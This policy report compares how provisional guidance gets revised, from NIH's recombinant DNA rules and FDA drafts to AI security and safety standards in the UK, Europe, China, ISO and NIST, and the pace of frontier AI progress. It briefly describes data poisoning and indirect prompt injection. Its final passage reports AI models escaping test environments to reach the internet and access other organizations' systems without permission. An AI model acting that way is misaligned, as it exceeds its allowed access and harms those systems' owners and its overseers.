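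In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another. They called the result recombinant DNA and often put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a bacterium that spread a toxin or a cancer virus.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces how the guidelines came about. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and recommended precautions based on how dangerous each experiment might be. NIH turned their report into guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976, before fully studying the consequences. Its draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), appeared eleven weeks later.

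The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks where staff worked through gloves built into closed cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would survive poorly if they escaped. EK1 was the usual laboratory strain, K-12. EK2 strains were weak enough that no more than one cell in 100 million should be able to maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 strains also had to pass tests in animals or people.

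Researchers could trade one kind of protection for the other. To clone random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, they could use an EK2 strain at P4 or an EK3 strain at P3. NIH banned the experiments it considered most dangerous, such as cloning the genes for powerful toxins.

NIH set the containment levels in its 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines high because the hazards were hypothetical, and it intended to lower them only on substantial evidence. But the guidelines had no procedure for doing so until NIH added one in December 1978. Any proposed change had to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a meeting of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director decided. NIH also appointed 14 new committee members, six of whom were not biologists.

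#### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH ran the best-known test of the risks. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, because a tiny dose infects a mouse and the infection is easy to detect. Working in a P4 laboratory, they put the virus's DNA into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection.

The results, published in 1979, were mostly reassuring. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. However, some mice became infected when the researchers injected them with a phage, a virus that attacks bacteria, carrying two copies joined end to end. This route was far less efficient than infection with polyoma itself. Supporters of relaxation concluded that cloning a virus made it less dangerous. Some critics replied that the experiment had shown a new way for a virus to reach an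 animal.

#### Which evidence led to which change?

The dates and changes in the table come mainly from Johnson. The last column is a judgment about how far the evidence explains each change.

| Revision | Main change | Evidence or argument at the time | Link to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for many experiments, and a procedure for revision | Meetings of infectious-disease experts, and studies in which K-12 survived poorly in the gut | Partial |
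| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many researchers now notified only a local committee | The polyoma results | Fairly strong |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further host cells | Experience with the earlier rules | Unclear |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts | A letter from local safety committees, and years without a known accident | Partial |
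| April 1982 | Rules stayed mandatory, with advance review of certain experiments | A dispute over making them voluntary | Mostly about enforcement |

The exemption of K-12 was a large change, because about 80 percent of studies used that strain. It also relied on a weaker kind of evidence than the polyoma work. Suppose laboratories had carried out 10,000 experiments without an accident. The true accident rate could still be as high as p, where

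(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

which gives about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If laboratories then ran 100,000 experiments a year, that rate would mean 30 accidents annually. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed an accident, which is doubtful if the result was a mild stomach illness. Rowe and Martin's experiment was more informative per mouse, because they created favorable conditions for an infection and looked for it.

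#### Did pressure matter more than evidence?

The historian Susan Wright argued that the scientific consensus behind the early relaxations came from a few small meetings, dominated by biomedical researchers who wanted to avoid regulation of their own work. In her account, they concentrated on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic rather than on the broader question of whether genetic engineering was safe. Commercial competition added to the pressure to relax the guidance as companies began to see a market.

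The chronology gives this account some support. NIH proposed its plan to assess the risks in April 1979, four months after it first relaxed the rules. In 1977 Congress was also considering bills ranging from laboratory licensing to a complete moratorium, so scientists had good reason to show that the existing system was reasonable.

But the advisory committee did not give researchers everything they asked for. In April 1981, two of its members, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, with no penalties. After months of competing drafts, the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The guidelines never legally bound companies without federal money, although most chose to comply.

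The relaxation also seems to have been right, since nobody is known to have traced an outbreak to cloning in K-12. This suggests that keeping the 1976 levels would have placed a heavy burden on research for little benefit. It does not refute Wright, because people under pressure can still reach a correct conclusion.

The guidelines are still in force fifty years later and now also cover synthetic DNA. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), researchers still need a local committee's approval before using disease-causing organisms as hosts for recombinant DNA.

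### FDA drafts that stayed drafts

The FDA has had formal rules for writing guidance since it issued *Administrative Practices and Procedures; Good Guidance Practices* (2000). It normally publishes a draft on any important or disputed subject, takes comments for about 60 days and then prepares a final version. The rules set no deadline for the final version.

In March 2015 the FDA told a Senate committee that it had not finalized 171 draft guidances published before the end of 2013, according to BioCentury's *FDA reports delays in finalizing draft guidances* (2015). RAPS's *FDA Withdraws 47 Outdated Guidance Documents* reports that the drafts finalized by the FDA's drug center took a median of 710 days, and the slowest took 5,405 days, or almost 15 years. These times understate how long the process took because they leave out drafts that were still waiting.

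Two months later the FDA withdrew 47 drafts. FDA's *Withdrawal of Draft Guidance Documents Published Before December 31, 2013* (2015) shows that 24 were more than ten years old and seven were more than twenty. The oldest, on medical tests for use at home, dated from October 1988. Another, on antibiotic-resistance genes in genetically engineered plants, dated from 1998. The FDA attributed the delays to higher priorities and a lack of resources, and said that new science had made a number of the drafts outdated.

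The backlog persisted. Conti (2025), in *The scope and contents of CDER's draft guidance portfolio*, counted 233 drafts at the drug center in January 2025. Thirty-five were more than ten years old, and the oldest were from 1998. The center's annual agendas, including FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), list the new and revised drafts it plans to publish but not the drafts it plans to finalize.

An outsider reading an FDA draft from 1998 cannot tell whether the agency still agrees with it. The advice may still be correct, and FDA staff can give companies newer advice in meetings, so the draft's age does not prove that the agency ignored new evidence.

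#### Why do companies follow a draft?

Neither drafts nor final guidance are legally binding, and companies may use another approach that satisfies the law. In practice they often feel they have no choice. Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, interviewed 135 people, including agency officials, industry lawyers and campaigners, about eight areas of US regulation. The interviews pointed to four reasons for following guidance:

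- A company may need the agency's approval before it can sell a product.
- An agency that inspects a company regularly will eventually find some violation, so the company wants to have earned its trust.
- Companies employ compliance officers, whose careers depend partly on good relations with regulators.
- Fighting an enforcement case can be expensive even if the company wins.

Approval is the strongest of these for drug makers. Suppose a clinical trial costs $100 million, and designing it to match a draft adds $5 million. Ignoring the draft saves money only if the chance that the FDA will reject the trial rises by less than 5 percentage points. Few companies would take that risk, especially since a rejection also means years of delay. A trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking approval almost always follow drafts, because a draft is the best available sign of what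 the FDA wants.

The FDA has encouraged this view by telling the Senate that its enforcement staff often reach the same conclusion as a draft, because the draft reflects current thinking. But in a 2016 letter, senators pointed out that every draft carries a notice that it will represent the agency's thinking only when final, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2016), an advocacy group.

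Parrillo found little sign that officials deliberately use guidance to avoid making formal rules. An agency that makes an exception for one company will hear complaints from that company's competitors and requests from others for the same treatment. Parrillo recommends explaining each exception in writing and then offering it to everyone in the same position, but admits that this takes staff time that agencies may not have.

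Draft guidance most harms learning when it leads companies to stop trying alternatives. If every company designs its trials the way a draft suggests, the FDA gets little evidence about whether another design would work better. A committee with a trial-use standard may have the same problem, but its members know they are supposed to be testing the standard.

To finish drafts faster without more money, the FDA would have to issue fewer optional guidance documents, an agency official said, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA defends guidance timekeeping but admits one document took 15 years* (2015). Companies had told the agency that they found guidance useful even in draft form.

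#### Targets and expiry

The FDA's device center aims to act on 80 percent of its draft guidance documents within three years of the end of the comment period, and on all of them within five years. Acting can mean finalizing a draft, withdrawing it, reopening it for comments or issuing another draft, so the center could meet the targets without finalizing anything. The targets also apply only "as resources permit". Still, meeting them requires the center to review each draft and decide what to do with it. In a separate review of its older final guidance, the center has withdrawn more than 200 documents.

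The FDA's COVID-19 guidance had a more natural end point in the expiry of the public health emergency, which forced the agency to decide on the whole collection at once. In March 2023, two months before the emergency expired, the FDA listed which documents would lapse with it and which it would revise and keep.

### Planned adaptation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for US programs that routinely updated their rules. To qualify, a program needed an advance commitment to re-examine its policy from scratch and an organized effort to gather new evidence for that review.

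McCray and colleagues began with the results of a 1992 order from President George H. W. Bush, which gave agencies 90 days to re-examine all their rules. A summary of the agencies' reports covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only 11 candidates. The researchers found 12 more by asking lawyers, officials and others, and added nine government-wide initiatives, for a total of 32.

McCray and colleagues then dropped any initiative that they could not show had taken place and led to substantive changes, which removed more than half. Six of the dropped initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that an agency had kept any of these promises.

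Some other agencies failed because they changed or removed rules without collecting evidence about their effects. The road safety agency had the opposite problem. It published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff did not know of any case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

The five remaining programs covered air pollution limits, aviation safety, monitoring of drugs after approval, human nutrition standards, and animal nutrition standards. The share across US regulation as a whole is probably much lower than 5 of 32, because McCray and colleagues searched informally and started with programs that someone had already described as reviewing their rules.

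#### What made review work?

The most developed program covers air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Policy officials consider changing a standard only after EPA scientists have summarized the research and an outside committee has checked the summary.

Congress also paid for a ten-year research program on airborne particles, aimed at the questions the next reviews would have to answer. The EPA had first regulated total dust and smoke. When studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, it switched to regulating those under 10 micrometers across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Estimates cited by McCray and colleagues imply that controlling particles produced about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

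Even this program often missed its deadlines, and the EPA began several reviews only after people sued it. They could sue because the law set the deadline. Re-examining drafts after three years was only a recommendation in the FDA's own 2011 report, so nobody could sue the FDA for failing to do it.

In aviation, accidents prompt the reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates each crash and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to adopt them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. Across all forms of transport, the authorities have carried out more than 80 percent of its recommendations.

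All five programs separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. The assessors can more easily admit that a rule is wrong because they did not write it. Wherever McCray and colleagues found planned review, outsiders had imposed it, and no agency had campaigned for it. They suggest two understandable reasons: a rule that may soon change is hard to enforce, and reversing a decision looks weak. Some officials also told them that budgets barely covered writing new rules and left no money to re-examine old ones.

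McCray and colleagues show that planned review is feasible, but they do not measure how much it improved the rules. Two of them later helped organize a 2016 conference on applying the idea to newer fields such as self-driving cars and synthetic biology (IRGC, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report*, 2018).

### Four conditions for revision

Together, the cases suggest that an agency is most likely to revise guidance when someone is responsible for it, someone pays for research, something triggers a review, and the agency is free to either tighten or loosen the guidance.

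| Case | Who was responsible? | Who paid for evidence? | What triggered a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | An advisory committee and the NIH director | NIH | Published proposals and regular public meetings |
| FDA drafts | The center that wrote the draft | Usually nobody in particular | Often nothing; targets at the device center |
| Airborne particles | EPA, with an outside committee | Congress, through EPA | A five-year deadline in law |
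| Aviation safety | An independent board, then the regulator | Congress | Each accident |
| Human nutrition | A panel of the National Academies | NIH until 1995, then various sponsors | Once about every five years, later whenever sponsors agreed |

Making a person or committee responsible for revision is not enough. The nutrition panel kept its role and expertise after it lost its core funding in 1995, but it could no longer keep to a schedule. A deadline has limited value without research, because reviewers who meet after five years with no new evidence can only repeat the old argument. Setting one can also encourage research. McCray and colleagues point out that researchers and their funders have little reason to study a question that looks permanently settled, but with a fixed review date they know when an answer will be useful.

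The authority to loosen a rule is probably the easiest condition to overlook. Officials who relax a precaution may be blamed if something goes wrong, while nobody sees the research that an unnecessary precaution prevents. NIH could start with strict containment partly because researchers could expect it to relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated. If they had expected the rules to be permanent, they would have had more reason to fight them. The EPA has also relaxed some standards and tightened others as a result of its reviews.

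An agency can more easily defend loosening or tightening its guidance if it states beforehand what evidence would justify each change. Before a test like the polyoma experiment, it could specify the infection rates at which it would lower or raise containment. Scientists could still dispute the thresholds, but they would have to do so before they knew which side the results favored.

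## What provisional documents exist for AI, and what do they show?

Governments and standards organizations have published provisional AI documents quickly, but little evidence exists yet about what happened when people used them. Two have already led to full standards, one in Europe and one in China. Each took about eighteen and a half months from first public draft to approval. The others include ISO specifications on AI in cars and on bias, and several drafts from NIST, the US standards agency.

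### From a British code to a European Standard

In May 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft code of practice for protecting AI systems from attack. The code covers attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. DSIT wanted the code to become the basis of a global standard at ETSI, the European standards organization for telecommunications and information technology. DSIT first planned to give ETSI the text in September 2024, according to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*.

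The trade association techUK (2024) reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. In the UK government's consultation, however, 80 percent of the 116 people and organizations that answered the question supported the plan (*Government response on AI cyber security*, 2025).

DSIT received 123 responses and changed the draft considerably. It added a principle on disposing of old models and data, and replaced the term "data controller", which has a different meaning in data protection law. Some respondents had found the testing rules too detailed, given that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. DSIT reduced the four testing provisions to two and put practical advice in a separate guide.

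Removing the detail was reasonable for a government that wanted wide support. But the lack of an agreed method is also a good reason to run a trial. DSIT could have set out one or two red-teaming methods and asked companies to report how well each worked.

The UK government published the finished version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025. The Code is voluntary and has 13 principles, divided into 72 numbered provisions. Of these provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement, marked by "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

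#### What did ETSI change?

ETSI's committee on securing AI published the text as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, about eleven weeks after the Code. The committee includes government bodies, international organizations and security experts. According to ETSI (2025), the specification has 13 principles and 72 more detailed ones, the same as the Code.

National standards bodies then voted, between 8 September and 8 December 2025, on making the specification a European Standard. It became EN 304 223, also titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

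The European Standard is very close to the British Code, with the same 72 provisions in the same order. No provision changed from a requirement to a recommendation or the reverse, and the six provisions on testing are identical. ETSI added links to the EU's AI Act, extended one definition to cover companies that maintain AI systems, and corrected a garbled sentence about disposing of data. One definition in the European Standard still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the British text.

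ETSI's specification *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying it, including a software tool from Nvidia and the 2023 beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Taken literally, this requirement meant that a company would need a rival's draft policy to comply. The European Standard's most useful correction was to list the same documents only as helpful background.

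At least one mistake remained after every round of review. DSIT said in its response that it had strengthened the provision on continuously monitoring systems from a recommendation to a requirement, but both the published Code and the European Standard use "should", which marks a recommendation. Either DSIT described the change backwards or it never made it. Anyone who compared the response with the Code could have noticed the discrepancy, which is some reason not to rely on consultation alone to find errors.

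| Step | Main changes | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Draft to UK Code, January 2025 | New principle on disposal, clearer roles, less detail on testing | Comments from readers |
| Code to TS 104 223, April 2025 | ETSI's format and reference lists | ETSI's drafting rules |
| TS to EN 304 223, December 2025 | Outside documents become background reading | Consultation and editing |

Experience of use probably played little part in any of these steps. The vote on the European Standard opened less than five months after ETSI published the specification, which is hardly enough time for a company to adopt 72 provisions and find out whether they prevent attacks. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) attributes the upgrade to consultation through national standards bodies in more than 30 countries. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, by Hall, a DSIT official, describes an online session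 on 6 November 2025 where people from industry could comment. Some of them may have tried the specification, but neither account mentions any results.

#### What does a company have to do?

Under the testing provisions, developers must ensure that the systems they release have been tested as part of a security assessment. Companies must also test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support. The provisions recommend using independent testers but do not require it.

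There is no pass mark and no minimum amount of testing. One company could spend an afternoon on its tests and another three months, and both could claim to comply. A separate ETSI specification on assessing conformance, TS 104 216, may narrow the difference.

The general wording does not go out of date when attackers change their methods, but it can leave out important threats. The introduction to the European Standard mentions indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read. None of the 72 provisions names it, although companies are supposed to consider AI-specific attacks in general. ETSI (2026) announced a further report applying the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive rules where necessary.

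Turning the specification into a European Standard mainly increased its authority. National standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards by 30 September 2026. That makes it harder for a European country to try a different approach through its own standards body. The standard is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it does not yet give a company a presumption of compliance.

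### China's technical document and national standard

China started earlier and was much more specific about testing. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a draft of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* for feedback on 11 October 2023 and the final version, known as TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. The final version was a technical document of the committee, not a national standard.

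A provider following TC260-003 had to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and ask its model a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The provider also had to run similar tests of whether the model refused questions it should refuse and answered ones it should answer.

A sample of 1,000 gives a fairly reliable result. A model that gives acceptable answers to 88 percent of all the questions in the bank has about a 3 percent chance of passing, and one that does so for 92 percent has about a 1 percent chance of failing.

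The weak point is that providers wrote their own questions, so a company with easy questions could pass with a worse model. The pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which might be tolerable for mild rudeness but not for instructions on making a weapon.

"Acceptable" also has a political meaning here. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the documents. In its introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), CSET explains that the rules are mainly meant to stop AI systems from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable. That content includes pornography and hate speech, but also criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. A high score therefore does not measure safety as most people outside China would understand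 it.

#### What happened to the test?

TC260 published the draft national standard on 17 May 2024, eleven weeks after the technical document. The government issued the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, according to CSET's translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

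In TC260-003, the assessment was part of the main requirements. The national standard instead puts its assessment methods in an annex marked as informative, as the contents page of the Chinese text shows (State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025)). The annex is about 13 pages, and the requirements chapters are about five.

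Informative text is not binding, so a provider with a better method could argue for it, and the committee could learn from the comparison. But in practice providers need the regulator's approval, and few will risk using another method if officials expect the ones in the annex, just as few drug makers risk departing from FDA draft guidance.

The change of status is the clearest difference in how the two documents treat testing. In other areas, the final standard is more demanding than the 2024 draft. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes that the final standard gives much more detail on best practices, such as procedures to prevent unauthorized use of personal information and copyrighted works in training data. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

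The committee had a better opportunity to learn from use than ETSI did. Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public had to register their services and submit a safety assessment, and China's internet regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024. The country's computer emergency response center helped draft the national standard, along with universities and laboratories. Officials could have seen which tests companies found confusing or too easy.

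They may well have used this experience in the eleven months between the draft and the final standard. But the Chinese case does not pass the test for learning either without published reasons for the changes, such as a count of failed assessments.

### AI in road vehicles

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It supplements the two car safety standards described earlier, ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers the limitations of a function. Neither was written mainly for components that learn from data.

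Suppose a carmaker trains a camera system to recognize pedestrians, mostly on daylight pictures. The camera works and the software has no conventional bug, but the system misses people at night. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers work out what the AI component must achieve for the car to be safe, choose and check the training data accordingly, and use the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also plan how to monitor the component once cars are on the road.

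The specification reaches the six-year limit for a PAS at the end of 2030. That timing suits the subject fairly well because carmakers take years to develop a new model. Cars designed under the specification from the start might go on sale around 2028, leaving about two years to collect evidence from the road.

Evidence about how easy the text is to apply could come much sooner, because engineers can report that a step is impractical long before any car reaches a customer. The three-year decision on a PAS would have been a natural time to collect these reports. ISO's new rules drop that decision, but the committee should probably hold a review at three years anyway.

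### A bias specification that arrived late

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 12791, a specification on treating unwanted bias, in 2024. It covers sources of bias, statistical measures of it and methods of reducing it. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that it does not specifically focus on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and say this raises questions about whether it applies to LLMs. ChatGPT had been available for more than a year when the specification was published.

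The full title limits the specification to "classification and regression" tasks, in which a system assigns something to a category or predicts a number. Bias is relatively easy to measure in such tasks. If hiring software accepts 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 similarly qualified women, the women's acceptance rate is two-thirds of the men's. Anyone can calculate this ratio, even if a committee disagrees about what ratio is acceptable.

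Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to write 200 reference letters, and it tends to call the men brilliant and the women hard-working. The letters contain no decisions to count, so someone first has to choose which words matter and how to score them. The result may change with the language or wording of the request. LLMs can also spread a bias further, because many companies build their products on the same model.

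The committee may not have been wrong to leave out LLMs. ISO projects can take three years, so it could have settled the scope before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Adding LLMs halfway through would have meant writing about a technology whose biases researchers were only beginning to measure, and would have delayed guidance on the older systems.

The specification remains useful because banks and employers still use classifiers, and a company that uses an LLM to accept or reject job applicants could apply the same measures to those decisions. But testing a chatbot's open-ended writing requires another document. Roberts and Ziosi mention one in development at IEEE, P3419, which will set criteria for evaluating LLMs.

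Renewing the specification unchanged would not solve this problem, even if its measures remained correct for classifiers. A separate specification for LLMs would probably be better than extending the original, because the committee could revise it more often without disrupting users of the original.

### NIST's drafts

NIST has tried to speed up AI standards by doing some of the writing before a committee starts. In 2025 it announced a pilot project for "zero drafts". NIST collects ideas from the public, writes a preliminary text, and then offers it to a standards organization, whose members can change or reject it. That year NIST published outlines for two zero drafts, one on documenting datasets and models and the other on testing and evaluating AI systems.

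Zero drafts should help people who cannot afford to send someone to committee meetings for three years, and they give the committee something definite to discuss. DSIT did much the same with its Code, and ETSI accepted nearly all of the text. If a committee accepts a zero draft as readily, the people who comment before the handover will have more influence than the committee's members, so the early consultation has to be thorough.

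NIST also writes its own guidance. In July 2024 its AI Safety Institute published a draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models, for instance to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The draft recommended that developers forecast what a planned model might be able to do, plan how to manage the risk, measure it before release and watch for misuse afterwards.

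A second draft followed in January 2025. In response to comments on the first draft, NIST added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, and said more about openly available models and about companies other than the original developer. The six months between drafts would have been enough for a developer to try the advice on a model, but NIST did not organize a trial to test whether following it reduced misuse.

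The guidance lost its political support when President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. President Biden had issued the order in October 2023, giving NIST 270 days to write the first version. A deadline set by an executive order ends when the order is revoked, and the FDA's drafts show that a document can stay unfinished when nobody is required to finish it.

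NIST continued its work on evaluation in January 2026 with a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. Such tests are a good subject for provisional guidance because two laboratories can apply the same advice to the same model within days and compare their scores. If the scores differ, NIST can look for an instruction that the laboratories interpreted differently.

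### Fast publication, thin evidence

The table collects the main dates.

| Document | First public draft | Provisional text | What followed or comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code and TS 104 223 | 15 May 2024 | Code on 31 January 2025, TS in April 2025 | EN 304 223, adopted on 8 December 2025 |
| TC260-003 | 11 October 2023 | 29 February 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025, issued on 25 April 2025 and in force from 1 November |
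| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not applicable | December 2024 | Conversion or withdrawal by the end of 2030 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Not applicable | 2024 | Periodic review, with no maximum life |
| NIST misuse guidance | July 2024 | Second draft in January 2025 | A final version at NIST's discretion |
| NIST benchmark guidance | January 2026 | The draft itself | A final version at NIST's discretion |
| NIST zero drafts | Outlines in 2025 | The zero drafts themselves | Transfer to a standards organization |

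These times are short for the field. The software assessment standard took more than ten years, and the carbon footprint specification took five to become a full standard. But the software project spent much of that time on trials, while the AI projects reached full standards without publishing any.

#### Who is using them?

The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) provides the best evidence of adoption for the British and European documents. Researchers surveyed 50 of the 111 companies that an earlier study had identified as selling AI security services. Of those surveyed, 92 percent had heard of the UK Code and 86 percent of the ETSI standard. Before the interviewers had mentioned either document, about half said they referred to each one when creating or selling services.

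The figures for actual work with clients were much lower, at 16 percent for the Code and 14 percent for the standard. The survey opened on 26 November 2025, before ETSI adopted the European Standard, so some respondents must have been thinking of the specification or the draft.

Companies that sell security services have a professional reason to know about security standards, but the developers and businesses that are supposed to follow those standards may know much less. The sample was also small and not statistically representative.

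Companies that knew the documents rated how much they expected them to influence their services, giving an average score of 6.1 out of 10. Even among those giving high scores, many thought the codes worked "less as a catalyst for change and more as a validation" of what they already did. A document that confirms what careful companies already do can still help buyers recognize good practice, but it won't prevent many attacks if only those companies follow it.

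Slovenia has also adopted the European Standard formally, publishing it as a national standard on 6 January 2026, according to the Slovenian listing for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Publication was compulsory, so it does not show whether any Slovenian company uses the standard. The UK led the way but has been slower to act. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the government would soon update the Code to match the standard, and in July the government was still promising to do so. The delay does little harm while the Code and the standard remain nearly identical.

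In China, other documents already depend on the national standard. An early and minor example is CSAC's guide to protecting children who use generative AI, *向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), which cites GB/T 45654-2025 as essential to its own application. The guide cites only the 2025 edition, so a corrected standard would not apply to its users until the guide was also revised.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards in general, with exceptions such as the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. One reason they gave is that industry groups and government institutes publish documents on the same subjects. These impressions are difficult to check because nobody maintains a public dataset of which companies follow which standards.

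#### Did using them make AI safer?

No study yet shows that using any of these documents made an AI system safer, and no published record traces a change in a later edition to experience with an earlier one. The documents may have helped, especially in China, where providers had to test their models before offering them to the public. But a registered service might have been just as safe without the test, and a company that follows ETSI's standard was probably more careful than average before adopting it.

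The standard's effect would be difficult to measure by counting real attacks. Suppose 10 percent of companies suffer a serious attack on an AI system each year, and following the standard lowers that to 5 percent. Researchers would need about 435 companies that follow the standard and 435 that don't for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also have to persuade every company to report attacks honestly.

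Testing the systems directly would be easier. The same red team could spend a fixed amount of time attacking systems at companies that follow the standard and at similar companies that don't, without knowing which is which. If it broke into 60 percent of the systems at companies that follow the standard and 80 percent of the others, about 82 systems in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The companies might still differ in other ways, so a better test would compare each system before and after its owner adopts the standard, with a comparison group that adopts it a year later. The testers could also record which provisions would have stopped each successful attack, and ETSI's committee could use that list to write the next edition.

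## How should frontier AI standards be timed?

Frontier AI models can improve considerably while a committee votes on a document about them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time. METR measures task length by how long skilled people need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the growth over t months is

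growth = 2^(t / 3.6)

The table applies this to the formal voting and comment periods at ISO and IEC, and to the 36 months a project may take. The last column uses METR's earlier estimate of a seven-month doubling time, which the blog post *METR Time Horizons* cites.

| Period | What happens in it | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | Ballot on a PAS | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
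| 20 weeks | Votes on a TS | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 38 weeks | Votes and comments on a full standard | 5.4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 36 months | Longest normal project | About 1,000-fold | About 35-fold |

These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A thousand times that is 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work for one person, and METR could hardly time people on tasks that long. The growth rate may also change again. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure still amounts to about tenfold growth a year.

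Growth estimates for short periods are much less sensitive to errors in the doubling time than those for long periods. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. With a 10 percent error, growth during an eight-week ballot would still be about 1.4-fold, but growth over three years could be anywhere from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold.

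The horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, models take about four months to improve by that much. A committee's eight-week ballot would therefore add less error through delay than the measurements may already contain.

The trend may also overstate progress on the subjects that matter most to some committees. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify as it has in programming and mathematics. It is hard to verify, for example, whether a chatbot treats people fairly.

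### Why a procedure ages more slowly than a test

A capability test becomes useless once the best models pass nearly all of it. METR has had this problem. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to find longer ones.

A committee can't easily solve this by making the test harder at the start. Suppose the test must stay useful through 38 weeks of voting and comment and then two years of use. At the current rate, time horizons would grow about 550-fold in that time. If today's best model has a horizon of 27 hours, the test would need tasks that take a person about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

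Some duties don't become obsolete as models become more capable, because they concern what a company does. A duty to report serious incidents within three days makes as much sense for a model with a horizon of a thousand hours as for one with a horizon of ten, and so does a duty to record which version of a model was running when something went wrong.

Procedures can still become outdated if their definitions do. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that in 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. A reporting rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered any of these incidents. Record keeping could also fail if agents produce too many logs for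 anyone to read.

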